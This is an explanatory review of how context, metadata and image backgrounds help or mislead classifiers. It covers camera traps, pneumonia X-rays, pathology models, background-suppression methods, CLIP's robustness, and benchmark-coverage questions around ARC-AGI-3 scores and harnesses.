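COSMO, the camera-trap system by Pahuja and colleagues, uses context only during training. It represents photographs, species, places and hours of the day as lists of numbers of equal length. A formula then scores how plausible a link between two of these items is:

$$\psi(h, r, t) = \sum_{i} h_i\, w_{r,i}\, t_i$$

Here $h$ and $t$ are the lists for the two items, and $w_r$ is a list of weights for the type of link, such as "photograph shows species" or "photograph was taken at place". Training raises the scores of true links and lowers those of false ones. The training links can also include those between a species and its genus or family. To identify a new photograph, the system scores its link with every species and picks the species with the highest score, without using place or time.

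The researchers trained COSMO on 129,809 images from 243 cameras in WILDS. They tested it on 42,791 images from 48 other cameras and used another 32 cameras for validation. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

| Model | Validation cameras | Test cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.7% | 71.6% |
| COSMO without context | 63.2% | 68.8% |
| COSMO with taxonomy | 62.8% | 72.4% |
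| COSMO with place | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| COSMO with time | 64.7% | 71.1% |
| COSMO with taxonomy and place | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| COSMO with taxonomy and time | 64.9% | 73.7% |
| COSMO with place and time | 63.0% | 74.2% |
| COSMO with all three | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Place and time as extra inputs | 27.3% | 39.6% |

Every version with context beat COSMO without context at the test cameras. Adding place improved results by 5.7 points, but the runs varied so much that the standard error is about 2.4 points. COSMO without context also did worse than ordinary training, so part of the gain makes up for a weakness of the method. The best version was 2.9 points ahead of ordinary training, with a standard error of about 2.5 points.

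Pahuja and colleagues highlight the version with the highest test accuracy, but a real user would have to choose a version before seeing the test results. The version with taxonomy and place did best at the validation cameras but scored 70.4% at the test cameras, slightly below ordinary training. These results suggest that place and time can help in training but don't establish a reliable advantage.

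It's also unclear why place helps. Pahuja and colleagues suggest that it acts as a regulariser, meaning it stops the network from fitting its training images too closely. But linking photographs to places rewards the network for recognising where a camera stands, which might make it rely more on the background.

Only the model in the last row is context-aware in the strict sense, because it receives the place and time along with each photograph. It scored 39.6%, far worse than ordinary training. Pahuja and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the training locations. With 243 cameras, the coordinates can almost identify each camera, and a network can learn which animals each one usually photographs, which doesn't help at a camera with new coordinates. About a third of the images had no coordinates, so the researchers filled in the average, which may not correspond to any real camera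 site.

A second dataset, from Mountain Zebra National Park in South Africa, used only taxonomy and time as context because the coordinates weren't public. COSMO scored 92.9% without context and 96.8% with both kinds. But ordinary training scored 96.2%, so most of the gain again disappears against the stronger baseline. A network given the time as an extra input scored 94.7%, which is 1.5 points below ordinary training. The loss was much larger at the WILDS cameras, which fits the idea that coordinates caused most of the damage there.

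Context had some benefits beyond overall accuracy. For WILDS species with at most 100 training images, accuracy at the test cameras rose from 16.3% with ordinary training to 19.0% with COSMO and place. Adding taxonomy also made the remaining errors slightly less serious. For example, COSMO without taxonomy labelled an ocelot, which is a cat, as a grey fox, which belongs to the dog family, but it avoided this mistake when taxonomy was added. Both effects could matter to a ranger looking for a rare cat, although 19% is still very low.

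### A random split can't test new sites

*Metadata augmented deep neural networks for wild animal classification* (Tøn, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from Norway. The researchers collected 170,000 camera-trap images and grouped the animals into 13 classes. ResNet-50 classified 98.3% of the test images correctly from the image alone. Accuracy rose to 98.9%, or about 100 fewer errors in 17,000 images, when they fed the metadata into the network's intermediate layers, and to 98.7% when they joined it to the image features at the end.

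However, the researchers report splitting the images into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and mention no separation by camera. Both sets therefore likely contain photographs from the same cameras, and probably from the same visits by an animal. The researchers leave regions outside Norway to future work. The result suggests that metadata can help a network at cameras in its training data, but not that it would help after the ranger moves a camera.

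The contrast with COSMO's baseline shows how much the train-test split may matter. In both studies, the researchers joined place and time to image features. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points in Norway, but at the new WILDS cameras it was 32 points lower than with ordinary training. The datasets and networks differ, but a network that memorises which animals each camera photographs could produce both results.

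Much of the Norwegian metadata also seems to come from the photographs themselves rather than from separately recorded variables. The researchers used existing networks to describe the scene in each photograph, with attributes such as leaves, clouds or mountains. Each image has 538 metadata numbers, of which 67 encode the date and time and four encode the position and temperature. The other 467 (87%) appear to be these scene descriptions. An improvement could therefore come from a second network's analysis of the same picture.

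Tøn and colleagues classified animals from metadata without the image and consider the results promising. They distinguished lynx from sheep with 94.8% accuracy using scene attributes alone, and sheep from wolves with 98.9% accuracy using the full metadata. But the network that produced the scene attributes had analysed the whole photograph, including the animal. These are also the best results from thousands of combinations of animals and metadata. When they had to distinguish among four kinds of animal, the best accuracy was 74.6%.

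Metadata didn't help every network, even at familiar cameras. A network with an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others, scored 80.5% without metadata and 79.5% with it. The researchers also note that including metadata adds parameters, so networks with and without it must be compared carefully.

### Controls for a convincing test

A test for the ranger would start by keeping whole sites out of the training data. The developers would then train a context-aware model and test it on photographs from the new sites with the correct context. Four controls, all on the same photographs, can show whether the context produced any gain:

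1. An equally large model without context shows whether size or architecture is responsible. The gas-sensor study lacked this control. Gupta and colleagues included it, and without it nobody could tell whether the transformer itself had caused the gain on the tumour slides.
2. The trained context-aware model with no context shows how much of the gain comes from training. This is how the 92.0% on the tumour slides came to light.
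3. Shuffled context gives each photograph the context of another, chosen at random from all the test sites. The model still receives the usual amount and kind of information, but the information no longer belongs to the photograph. If accuracy stays the same, the model isn't using the connection between the two.
4. Wrong context pairs every photograph with one particular mistaken setting, such as a batch from a desert for photographs from a forest. This measures how much accuracy the ranger would lose by entering the wrong site.

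Shuffled context is a necessary comparison because an empty context can be misleading. In the handwriting test, Gupta and colleagues also tried Adaptive Risk Minimization, a method that condenses a batch into a summary. With 100 characters of context it scored 84.6%, about 5 points above the 79.3% from ordinary training. With no context it scored 49.5%, so comparing it only with itself would suggest that context adds 35 points. A model that has always received context in training can fail without it because an empty context is itself an unfamiliar input.

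Shuffling contexts at test time tests how a trained network uses the information in them. Mixing environments in the training contexts, as in the last column of the first table, can't replace this test because it changes what the network learns. For example, one could give the handwriting network 100 characters by a different writer. If accuracy stayed near 87.8%, the benefit would come from having more characters to compare. If it fell to 78.7% or below, the benefit would depend on the characters coming from the same writer.

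The developers also need enough training runs and enough test sites. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as it roughly does for COSMO, the difference between two models' mean accuracies has a standard error of 2.4 points after three runs of each. A gain of 2.9 points would exceed two standard errors only after about nine runs of each. More runs can't make up for a shortage of sites. The Mountain Zebra test has 18,417 images, but they come from only three cameras, so one unusual camera could determine which model scores best.

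## When does context itself cause the mistake?

If a ranger records the wrong site, a context-aware model receives misleading information. The background of a photograph can also mislead an ordinary classifier, even though no one enters any context. The classifier learned from its training data which backgrounds go with which animals, and these associations, like anything else it learned, can fail in a new forest.

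The background can mislead a classifier in the same way as an animal's position does in the fox and badger example. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds in the training photographs are in their usual habitat. Water then favours "waterbird" by 19 to 1, which outweighs a shape that favours "landbird" by 9 to 1. "Waterbird" is the best guess where birds keep to their habitat that closely, but if both kinds are over water half the time, the best guess is "landbird".

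### Birds on the wrong background

If each kind of object always appears with the same background in training, nothing in the data limits how much a network relies on that background. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, give an example using Waterbirds-100, where every training waterbird is at a waterfront and every training landbird is on land. Their ResNet-50 correctly classified 98.7% of test birds in their usual habitat but only 41.7% in the other habitat. Guessing would get 50%, so the background outweighed the bird in most of the mismatched images.

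A few exceptions in the training data seem to help a lot. In the more common version of Waterbirds, a small share of the training birds have the other background. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 reached 88.5% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. That experiment used a corrected copy of the dataset, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable.

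Backgrounds also matter in everyday photographs, where they are less closely linked to the objects. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50 networks, one trained only on pictures of the nine classes and the other on all of ImageNet.

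| Test picture | Trained on nine classes | Trained on all of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The second and third rows make the fairest comparison, because both involve cutting and pasting. Without the matching background, the first network loses 14 points and the one trained on all of ImageNet loses 6. Xiao and colleagues couldn't explain why it relied less on backgrounds. Neither the larger number of images nor the finer classes seemed to account for it.

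They also looked for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class instead. That figure is relevant to someone trying to fool the system, but it says little about ordinary use. On the other hand, about 35% of the original pictures needed their background, meaning that the network got the whole picture right but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. (Some of those failures may come from the editing.)

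Newer networks have the same weakness. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 of them on objects pasted onto backgrounds that ranged from closely related to unrelated. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points across that range, and the decline was steady on average. But on a minority of backgrounds, more often human-made scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose as the background became less related.

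Bersch and colleagues count two classes as related if ten trained classifiers use similar feature weights to recognise them. When they measured distance by word meaning instead, the curves looked different. The result therefore applies to backgrounds typical of classes that classifiers recognise in similar ways, which may not be the backgrounds a person would call fitting.

In one network that was examined closely, some errors occurred even though many patches of the image pointed to the right object. A second step that used those patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points, although this gain was measured on the same images used to design the step. In such cases, the network gives too little weight to evidence it already has.

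### The pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

The background can also consist of things no doctor would look at. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana for external validation. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The table gives the AUROC for separating X-rays with pneumonia from those without.

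| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0% | 69.5% | 77.3% | 72.5% |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7% | 80.2% | 86.2% | 75.6% |
| Both | 73.3% | 80.5% | 93.1% | 81.5% |

The network trained on both sources scores 93.1% on the pooled test, but does much worse on each source separately. It can score well on the pooled test by recognising the hospital because, according to the published figures, about 92% of the pooled X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only about 20% of those without. If one X-ray with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, there is a 73.6% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A program that rates every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray gets all of these pairs right without looking for pneumonia.

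Suppose the network did exactly that, and ranked patients from the same source as well as it did in the separate tests. Its AUROC would be

$$0.736 \times 1 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.064 \times 0.733 + 0.016 \times 0 \approx 0.931$$

The other three terms cover pairs within Mount Sinai, pairs within the NIH, and pairs of a sick NIH patient and a healthy Mount Sinai patient. The total matches the reported figure. Other combinations could produce the same number, but the network could have reached it without being better at finding pneumonia. Sorting patients by hospital alone, with ties broken at random, gives 86%, and Zech and colleagues report 86.1% for that method.

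A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two training sources. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Covering it would not solve the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished all emergency-department X-rays from those taken on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia.

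The result people usually quote, the fall from 93.1% to 81.5% in Indiana, needs careful interpretation. Pooling the data made the internal score far too high, but it didn't make the network worse at reading X-rays from elsewhere. The network did better in Indiana than it did on either training source separately, and it also outperformed the networks trained on one source there.

Another experiment suggests that the hospital cue can also worsen a model's performance at a new hospital. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia. When both sources had the same rate, the AUROC was 73.9% internally and 73.2% in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUROC was 89.9% internally and 64.1% in Indiana. All four training sets with unequal rates gave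 lower scores in Indiana than the balanced set. But the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are uncertain by about 9 to 10 points either way.

Even when it is accurate, this use of context doesn't help a doctor at a single hospital. All her patients come from that hospital, so identifying the hospital can't help her decide which of them have pneumonia.

### Do current medical models still do this?

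The clearest recent evidence comes from tissue slides. Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, which leaves a signature of the medical centre in each image. Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network that turns a slide image into general-purpose features for later tasks. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of these models. For each image they found the 50 others with the most similar features, then computed

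$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same medical centre}}$$

over all images. Nine models scored below 1, so their features grouped images more by centre than by cancer type. The tenth, Virchow2, scored 1.2. From the features of a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier named the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

A model can encode the centre without using it for a diagnosis, so de Jong and colleagues also traced errors. Because their classifier gives each image the most common label among its nearest neighbours, they could identify the neighbours that contributed to a wrong answer. If the centre made no difference, 20% of those neighbours would come from the image's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. The share could be lower in a finished product, because a classifier trained on the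 features might learn to ignore the centre.

Later work supports this. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study of 20 such models that scored from 0.463 to 0.877, out of a maximum of 1, on a newer version of the index. Correcting for stain and centre reduced the losses between centres but didn't eliminate them. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) still found no model that was robust on all samples. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training raised the index for every model tested, by 0.05 to 0.37, with only small changes in how well the features separated the biological classes.

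The evidence on chest X-rays is weaker. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that several kinds of network trained on public datasets performed well on internal data but consistently poorly on external data, mostly because of false alarms. It attributes this drop in performance to the datasets rather than the networks, but such a drop can have many causes besides the hospital cue.

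In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested whether MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text, uses chest drains as a shortcut for recognising collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so a drain in the picture often means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. An older network had an AUROC of 94.0% on X-rays with drains and 77.0% on those without. With MedCLIP's features, the figures were 84.0% and 81.2%. This second gap is small, and the drain labels for healthy lungs were unreliable. Pedersen and colleagues found an unlabelled drain in three of the five images they inspected.

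### Suppressing the background

One remedy is to train the network to ignore whatever lies outside the object. Setpal and Liu do this by changing the error measure. Their networks divide an image into a grid of patches, and each label's score is a sum of contributions from the patches. Write $c_{ij}$ for how strongly a patch favours the correct label over a rival. Ordinary training adds up all the patches, so a helpful background lowers the error just as a clear view of the bird does. Context-regularised cross-entropy (CR-CE) treats the background differently. With one rival label, the error is

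$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{object}} c_{ij} + \sum_{\text{background}} |c_{ij}|\Big)\Big)$$

Because of the absolute value, a background patch raises the error whichever label it favours. Suppose the object patches add up to 2 and the background patches to 3, all in favour of the correct label. The ordinary error is only 0.007, so training has almost nothing to correct. The CR-CE error is 1.31, and it falls to 0.13 if the background contributions shrink to zero.

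Training requires a mask showing where the object is, but a rough outline drawn by another program is enough. The finished network needs no mask. The table gives results for the standard grid of 7 × 7 patches. ImageNet-BG contains ImageNet photographs with their backgrounds replaced. Spawrious contains computer-generated images of dogs, and its test images show the breeds in new surroundings.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | CR-CE |
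|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-100, usual habitat | 98.7% | 94.4% |
| Waterbirds-100, other habitat | 41.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet-BG | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Spawrious, hardest version | 81.5% | 87.5% |

CR-CE's gains are large when background and label are closely linked in the training data. On ImageNet, it gains about a point on images with replaced backgrounds and loses about a point on ordinary ones. With a finer grid of 14 × 14 patches, it gains 2.1 points and loses 1.1. On Waterbirds-100, an earlier method called Causal Feature Alignment scored 72.7% on birds in the other habitat and CR-CE scored 73.3%, a difference within the variation between runs.

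Even with CR-CE, accuracy in the other habitat is 21 points lower than in the usual one. The network may still be using the background indirectly. A ResNet-50 computes each patch's features from a much larger area of the image, so information about the water can enter through a patch that the mask counts as bird. Setpal and Liu note that their method doesn't naturally extend to transformers, which mix information from all patches even more thoroughly.

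*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) also applied suppression to the pneumonia problem, training a classifier to ignore whether the X-rays passed through the patient from the front or the back. The direction can hint at illness because patients too sick to stand are usually X-rayed from the front. The resulting classifier did better than an ordinary one on data from hospitals not included in its training.

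### Scoring the object and the whole picture separately

Janouskova and colleagues object that suppression throws away information a system sometimes needs. Their method, RCOR, keeps two answers and chooses between them. A detector first draws boxes around anything that looks like an object and gives each box a score $w$ for how object-like its contents are. A classifier then labels each cropped box with some confidence $p$, and the method keeps the crop with the highest $w \times p$. It also labels the whole picture, with confidence $p_F$. If $w_1$ is the highest box score, the crop's label wins when

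$$w\,p > w_1\,p_F$$

and otherwise the whole picture's label does. With a single box the scores cancel, so the more confident answer wins. In one of the paper's examples, the crop gives "apple" at 99% and the whole picture "tennis ball" at 89%, so the method correctly answers "apple". In another, the crop of a car gives "plug" at 46% and the whole picture "car" at 80%, and the surroundings rescue the answer.

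These results are for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The last column shows results for a simpler alternative that crops the edges of the image without first locating an object.

| Test pictures | Whole picture | Object crop | RCOR | Centre of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.9% |
| Animals, common backgrounds | 87.3% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 89.7% |
| Animals, rare backgrounds | 71.6% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
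| ImageNet-A, chosen because classifiers fail on them | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 13.8% |
| Fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% | – |
| Spawrious dogs | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% | – |

For the fungi and dogs, the researchers trained one network on whole pictures and another on crops. CR-CE lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but RCOR does not. Cutting off the edges of the picture gives 5.1 points of the 6.1-point gain for animals on rare backgrounds, so much of the benefit there may come from making the animal larger in the frame. The detector matters far more on ImageNet-A. The researchers acknowledge that combining two predictions can also raise accuracy by itself.

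The dog pictures show a weakness in how RCOR chooses between answers. It picks the more confident one, and a network that has learned a shortcut can be very confident even when it is wrong. The whole-picture network is right on only 38% of these pictures, yet RCOR picks its answer over the crop's often enough to lower accuracy by 11 points. RCOR also depends on finding the right object. On Hard ImageNet, a set of pictures with strong links between object and background, it did no better than using the whole picture alone, which the researchers attribute to the detector.

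Accuracy on fungi fell by 2.6 points when the network saw only the crop. Many fungus species grow in particular surroundings, such as on certain wood or in certain soil, so removing the background can remove evidence about the species. The detector was also less precise on fungi, which may account for part of the loss.

### When a location record hides a correct answer

Recorded variables can mislead a system just as a visible background can. Suppose a camera in England photographs an escaped wallaby. The image classifier gives 95% to "wallaby" and 5% to "hare", but local records contain 9,999 hares for every wallaby. If the system multiplies the two sources, as in the toad example, the wallaby's probability drops to 0.2%. The classifier would have to be more than 99.99% confident for "wallaby" to rank first. If the location model assumes that a species is absent where nobody has reported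 it, even that confidence may not be enough.

SpeciesNet's country rule does less harm in this case, because the ranger gets a vague answer instead of a wrong one.

These errors barely change average accuracy. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal outside its usual range, a prior that makes the system misidentify all of them lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and it could easily raise accuracy by more than that by separating look-alikes. The method would then look like an improvement while missing every newly arrived species, which may be what the ranger most wants to know about. Adding place and time as inputs also made a network perform much worse at new WILDS cameras, but that is a different problem, because the network had probably memorised its training sites.

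RCOR's idea of keeping the sources apart would help here too. The system could store the label from the image alone next to the label adjusted for location, and ask a person to check the image when the adjustment removes a confident label. Most of these cases will probably be hares, but a person can settle each one with a glance at the picture.

### Choosing between suppression and use

Whether suppression pays depends on how often the background misleads. If it costs $c$ points on photographs with the usual background and gains $g$ points on those with a conflicting one, it raises overall accuracy when the share of conflicting photographs is more than

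$$\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For CR-CE on Waterbirds-100, $c$ is 4.3 and $g$ is 31.6, so suppression has a net benefit once more than 12% of the birds are in the other habitat. On ImageNet, the break-even share is 54% with the standard grid and 34% with the finer one. Few collections of ordinary photographs have that many misleading backgrounds.

Overall accuracy isn't always what matters, though. An attacker can choose the background, so a security system should rely on it very little, even if the background rarely conflicts with the object in ordinary data. Suppressing a cue is also safer when it reflects how people collected the data, like the marker on an X-ray. If a hospital's pneumonia rate is relevant, staff can enter it as a separate number and update it when it changes, which they can't do with a rate the network has learned from the look of the images.

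Using the background makes more sense when it has a stable physical connection with the label, as with fungi and the wood they grow on, or when the object is too small or blurred to identify alone. The ranger's easiest check is to run the classifier on the labelled local photographs twice, once on whole pictures and once on crops around the animal. If the classifier does better on the crops, the background is probably doing more harm than good in the new forest.

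## Do general-purpose models cope better with novel cases?

The ranger could show the photograph to a general-purpose model instead of repairing a wildlife classifier. One such model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, accepts text and images and answers in words. General-purpose models learn from data far more varied than any camera-trap collection. The ranger can also add context to the request, such as instructions, labelled examples or pages from a field guide.

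If the general-purpose model correctly names an animal that the classifier gets wrong, its training data may have included that animal, in which case the animal wasn't novel to the model. Alternatively, the model may have inferred the answer from the photograph and the added context. Only this kind of inference might help with an animal that nobody has photographed or described.

### CLIP and varied training data

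Much of the evidence on coverage comes from CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$ and the other turns a text into a list $t$, both rescaled to length 1. Given several candidate texts, the confidence in text $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,z(x)\cdot t_k/\tau}}{\sum_r e^{\,z(x)\cdot t_r/\tau}}$$

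The product $z(x)\cdot t_k$ measures how similar the picture and the text are, and $\tau$ sets how sharply confidence responds to that similarity. The training data are captioned pictures from the internet. During training, the candidates are all the captions in a batch, and the program adjusts both networks to raise the confidence in each picture's own caption. After training, the user can type in any names as candidates. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled pictures.

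Suppose a photograph of a musky rat-kangaroo has a similarity of 0.30 to "fox" and 0.25 to "badger". If $\tau$ is 0.01 and those are the only candidates, "fox" gets 99.3%. If the ranger adds "musky rat-kangaroo" and its similarity is 0.31, that name gets 73% and "fox" drops to 27%. The ranger can change CLIP's list of labels, but CLIP still has to choose from that list, and it can be just as overconfident as an ordinary classifier when the right name is missing.

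CLIP attracted attention because it did better on new collections of images than its accuracy on familiar ones predicted. Miller and colleagues found that for ordinary classifiers, accuracy on new images usually rises in a straight line with accuracy on familiar ones. If classifiers that get 76% of familiar photographs right typically get 50% on a new collection, then a model that gets 76% and 65% is 15 points above the line, and its accuracy on familiar photographs doesn't explain the difference.

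Several differences could explain CLIP's large gains in robustness. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) lists three differences between CLIP and typical models: its error measure, its training data and its use of captions as labels. Experiments in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) ruled out the error measure, the captions and the number of training pictures as explanations. Replacing ImageNet's pictures with YFCC, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr, changed robustness substantially. The paper concludes that the choice of training data is the main cause and that other factors contribute little or nothing.

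Ordinary classifiers showed the same pattern. More training data of the same kind hardly helped them with images from new cameras and didn't move them off the line.

CLIP likely does better in new settings because its training data included similar examples. A cartoon fox is out-of-distribution for a classifier trained only on photographs, but a large web collection probably contains many cartoon foxes. CLIP's robustness is therefore evidence that its training data covered more cases, not that it can handle cases the data left out.

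### Rare things need far more data

Even a huge collection covers some things much better than others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) compared how often a concept occurs in a model's training data with how well the model later handles it. For CLIP models, the study used four training collections, the largest with about 400 million captioned pictures, and 17 classification datasets that included birds, aircraft, flowers and satellite images. Performance on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency $n$:

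$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Suppose $b$ is 10 percentage points and the model recognises an animal with 100 training pictures 30% of the time. To reach 60%, it would need 100,000 pictures of that animal.

A larger collection with the same mix of animals doesn't close the gap between common and rare ones. If foxes have a million pictures, the formula gives 70% for foxes and 30% for the rare animal. Ten times as many pictures of each raises these to 80% and 40%, which are still 40 points apart. The gap narrows only when the common animals approach 100%, or when somebody collects pictures of the rare ones, as the Wildlife Observatory of Australia did for SpeciesNet. The formula also can't be applied to an animal with no pictures, because zero has no logarithm.

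These results are for models from before 2024, and the slope may differ for current ones. Current models also learn from a lot of text. A written description of a rare animal's feet and tail could partly make up for missing pictures, if the model can connect the words with the features in an image.

### Puzzles built to be unfamiliar

Testing whether a model can work things out requires tasks its training data didn't cover. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes such a test, a set of short games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, select a cell or undo its last move. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by trying things.

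The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, and rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, and it deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation included it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

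A model's score depends on how many actions it takes. If a typical person who completes a level takes $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level score is $(h/a)^2$, with a limit on the credit for using fewer actions than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as that person scores 25% on the level. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the fifth for 5/15.

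A model that finished only the first level of every game in ARC-AGI-3, as efficiently as a person, would score 6.7%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the Standard harness, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves.

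By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. These figures can't be compared with the 62.7% because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores may come from either of two harnesses. The 99.95% listed for GPT-6 matches its result with a more generous harness than the one used for the 62.7%.

Not every recent model does well. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 is an earlier test in which a model infers a rule from a few worked examples. The harness may explain part of the difference, but a model that does well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle may still do poorly on another.

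### Did training cover the games?

A developer can prepare a model for the private games without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can generate puzzles of the right type and attempt them while a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process, perhaps for millions of puzzles. With such dense coverage, a new puzzle is never far from one in the training data, so the model has little left to work out.

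The foundation believes that this happened with its two earlier tests, intentionally or not. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called green colour 3 and magenta colour 6. The puzzles use those codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data contained material about the test, but it doesn't show how much that material helped.

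Claude Opus 5, the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3 became public, shows signs of something similar. On ARC-AGI-3, it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored around 20%. But on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning described in The Decoder, it scored 43.4, statistically level with Fable 5. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have guessed them from similar games rather than discovered them by exploring. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

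Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre. ARC Prize instead attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Ning's comparison is the more informative of the two because it varies how familiar the rules are, but a couple of games are too few to determine which explanation is right, and we can't tell from them what Anthropic trained on.

GPT-6 Astra's results also fit both explanations. In its more generous harness, it used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It may learn more from each move than people do, or it may start with better guesses about how such games work. Its notes are some evidence for the first explanation, since they record rules, positions and unfinished plans specific to the game in progress.

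Unless the private games leaked, Astra must have inferred at least those details. Most plausibly, its training covered the genre and it inferred how the individual game worked. In-Context Risk Minimization aims at the same kind of adaptation, since a network trained on many camera sites learns how to adjust to another one. Neither case shows that a model can adjust to a kind of novelty absent from its training.

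### What a model gains from its own earlier reasoning

Comparing the two harnesses also tests the effect of context, since the model's parameters are the same in both. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
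|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The richer context adds between 36 and 80 points. With it, the effort setting hardly matters, and Astra does better with no extra reasoning than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. ARC Prize says the Standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve each game, so the gain must come from better use of that information. The adapter both preserves the reasoning and condenses the history, and the results don't show which matters more.

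When comparing models, it is easy to mistake a better harness for a better model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored using the Standard harness. OpenAI later ran Sol with similar memory settings and got 38.3%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is nearly five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims only a tripling, so OpenAI's baseline was probably higher than 7.8%.

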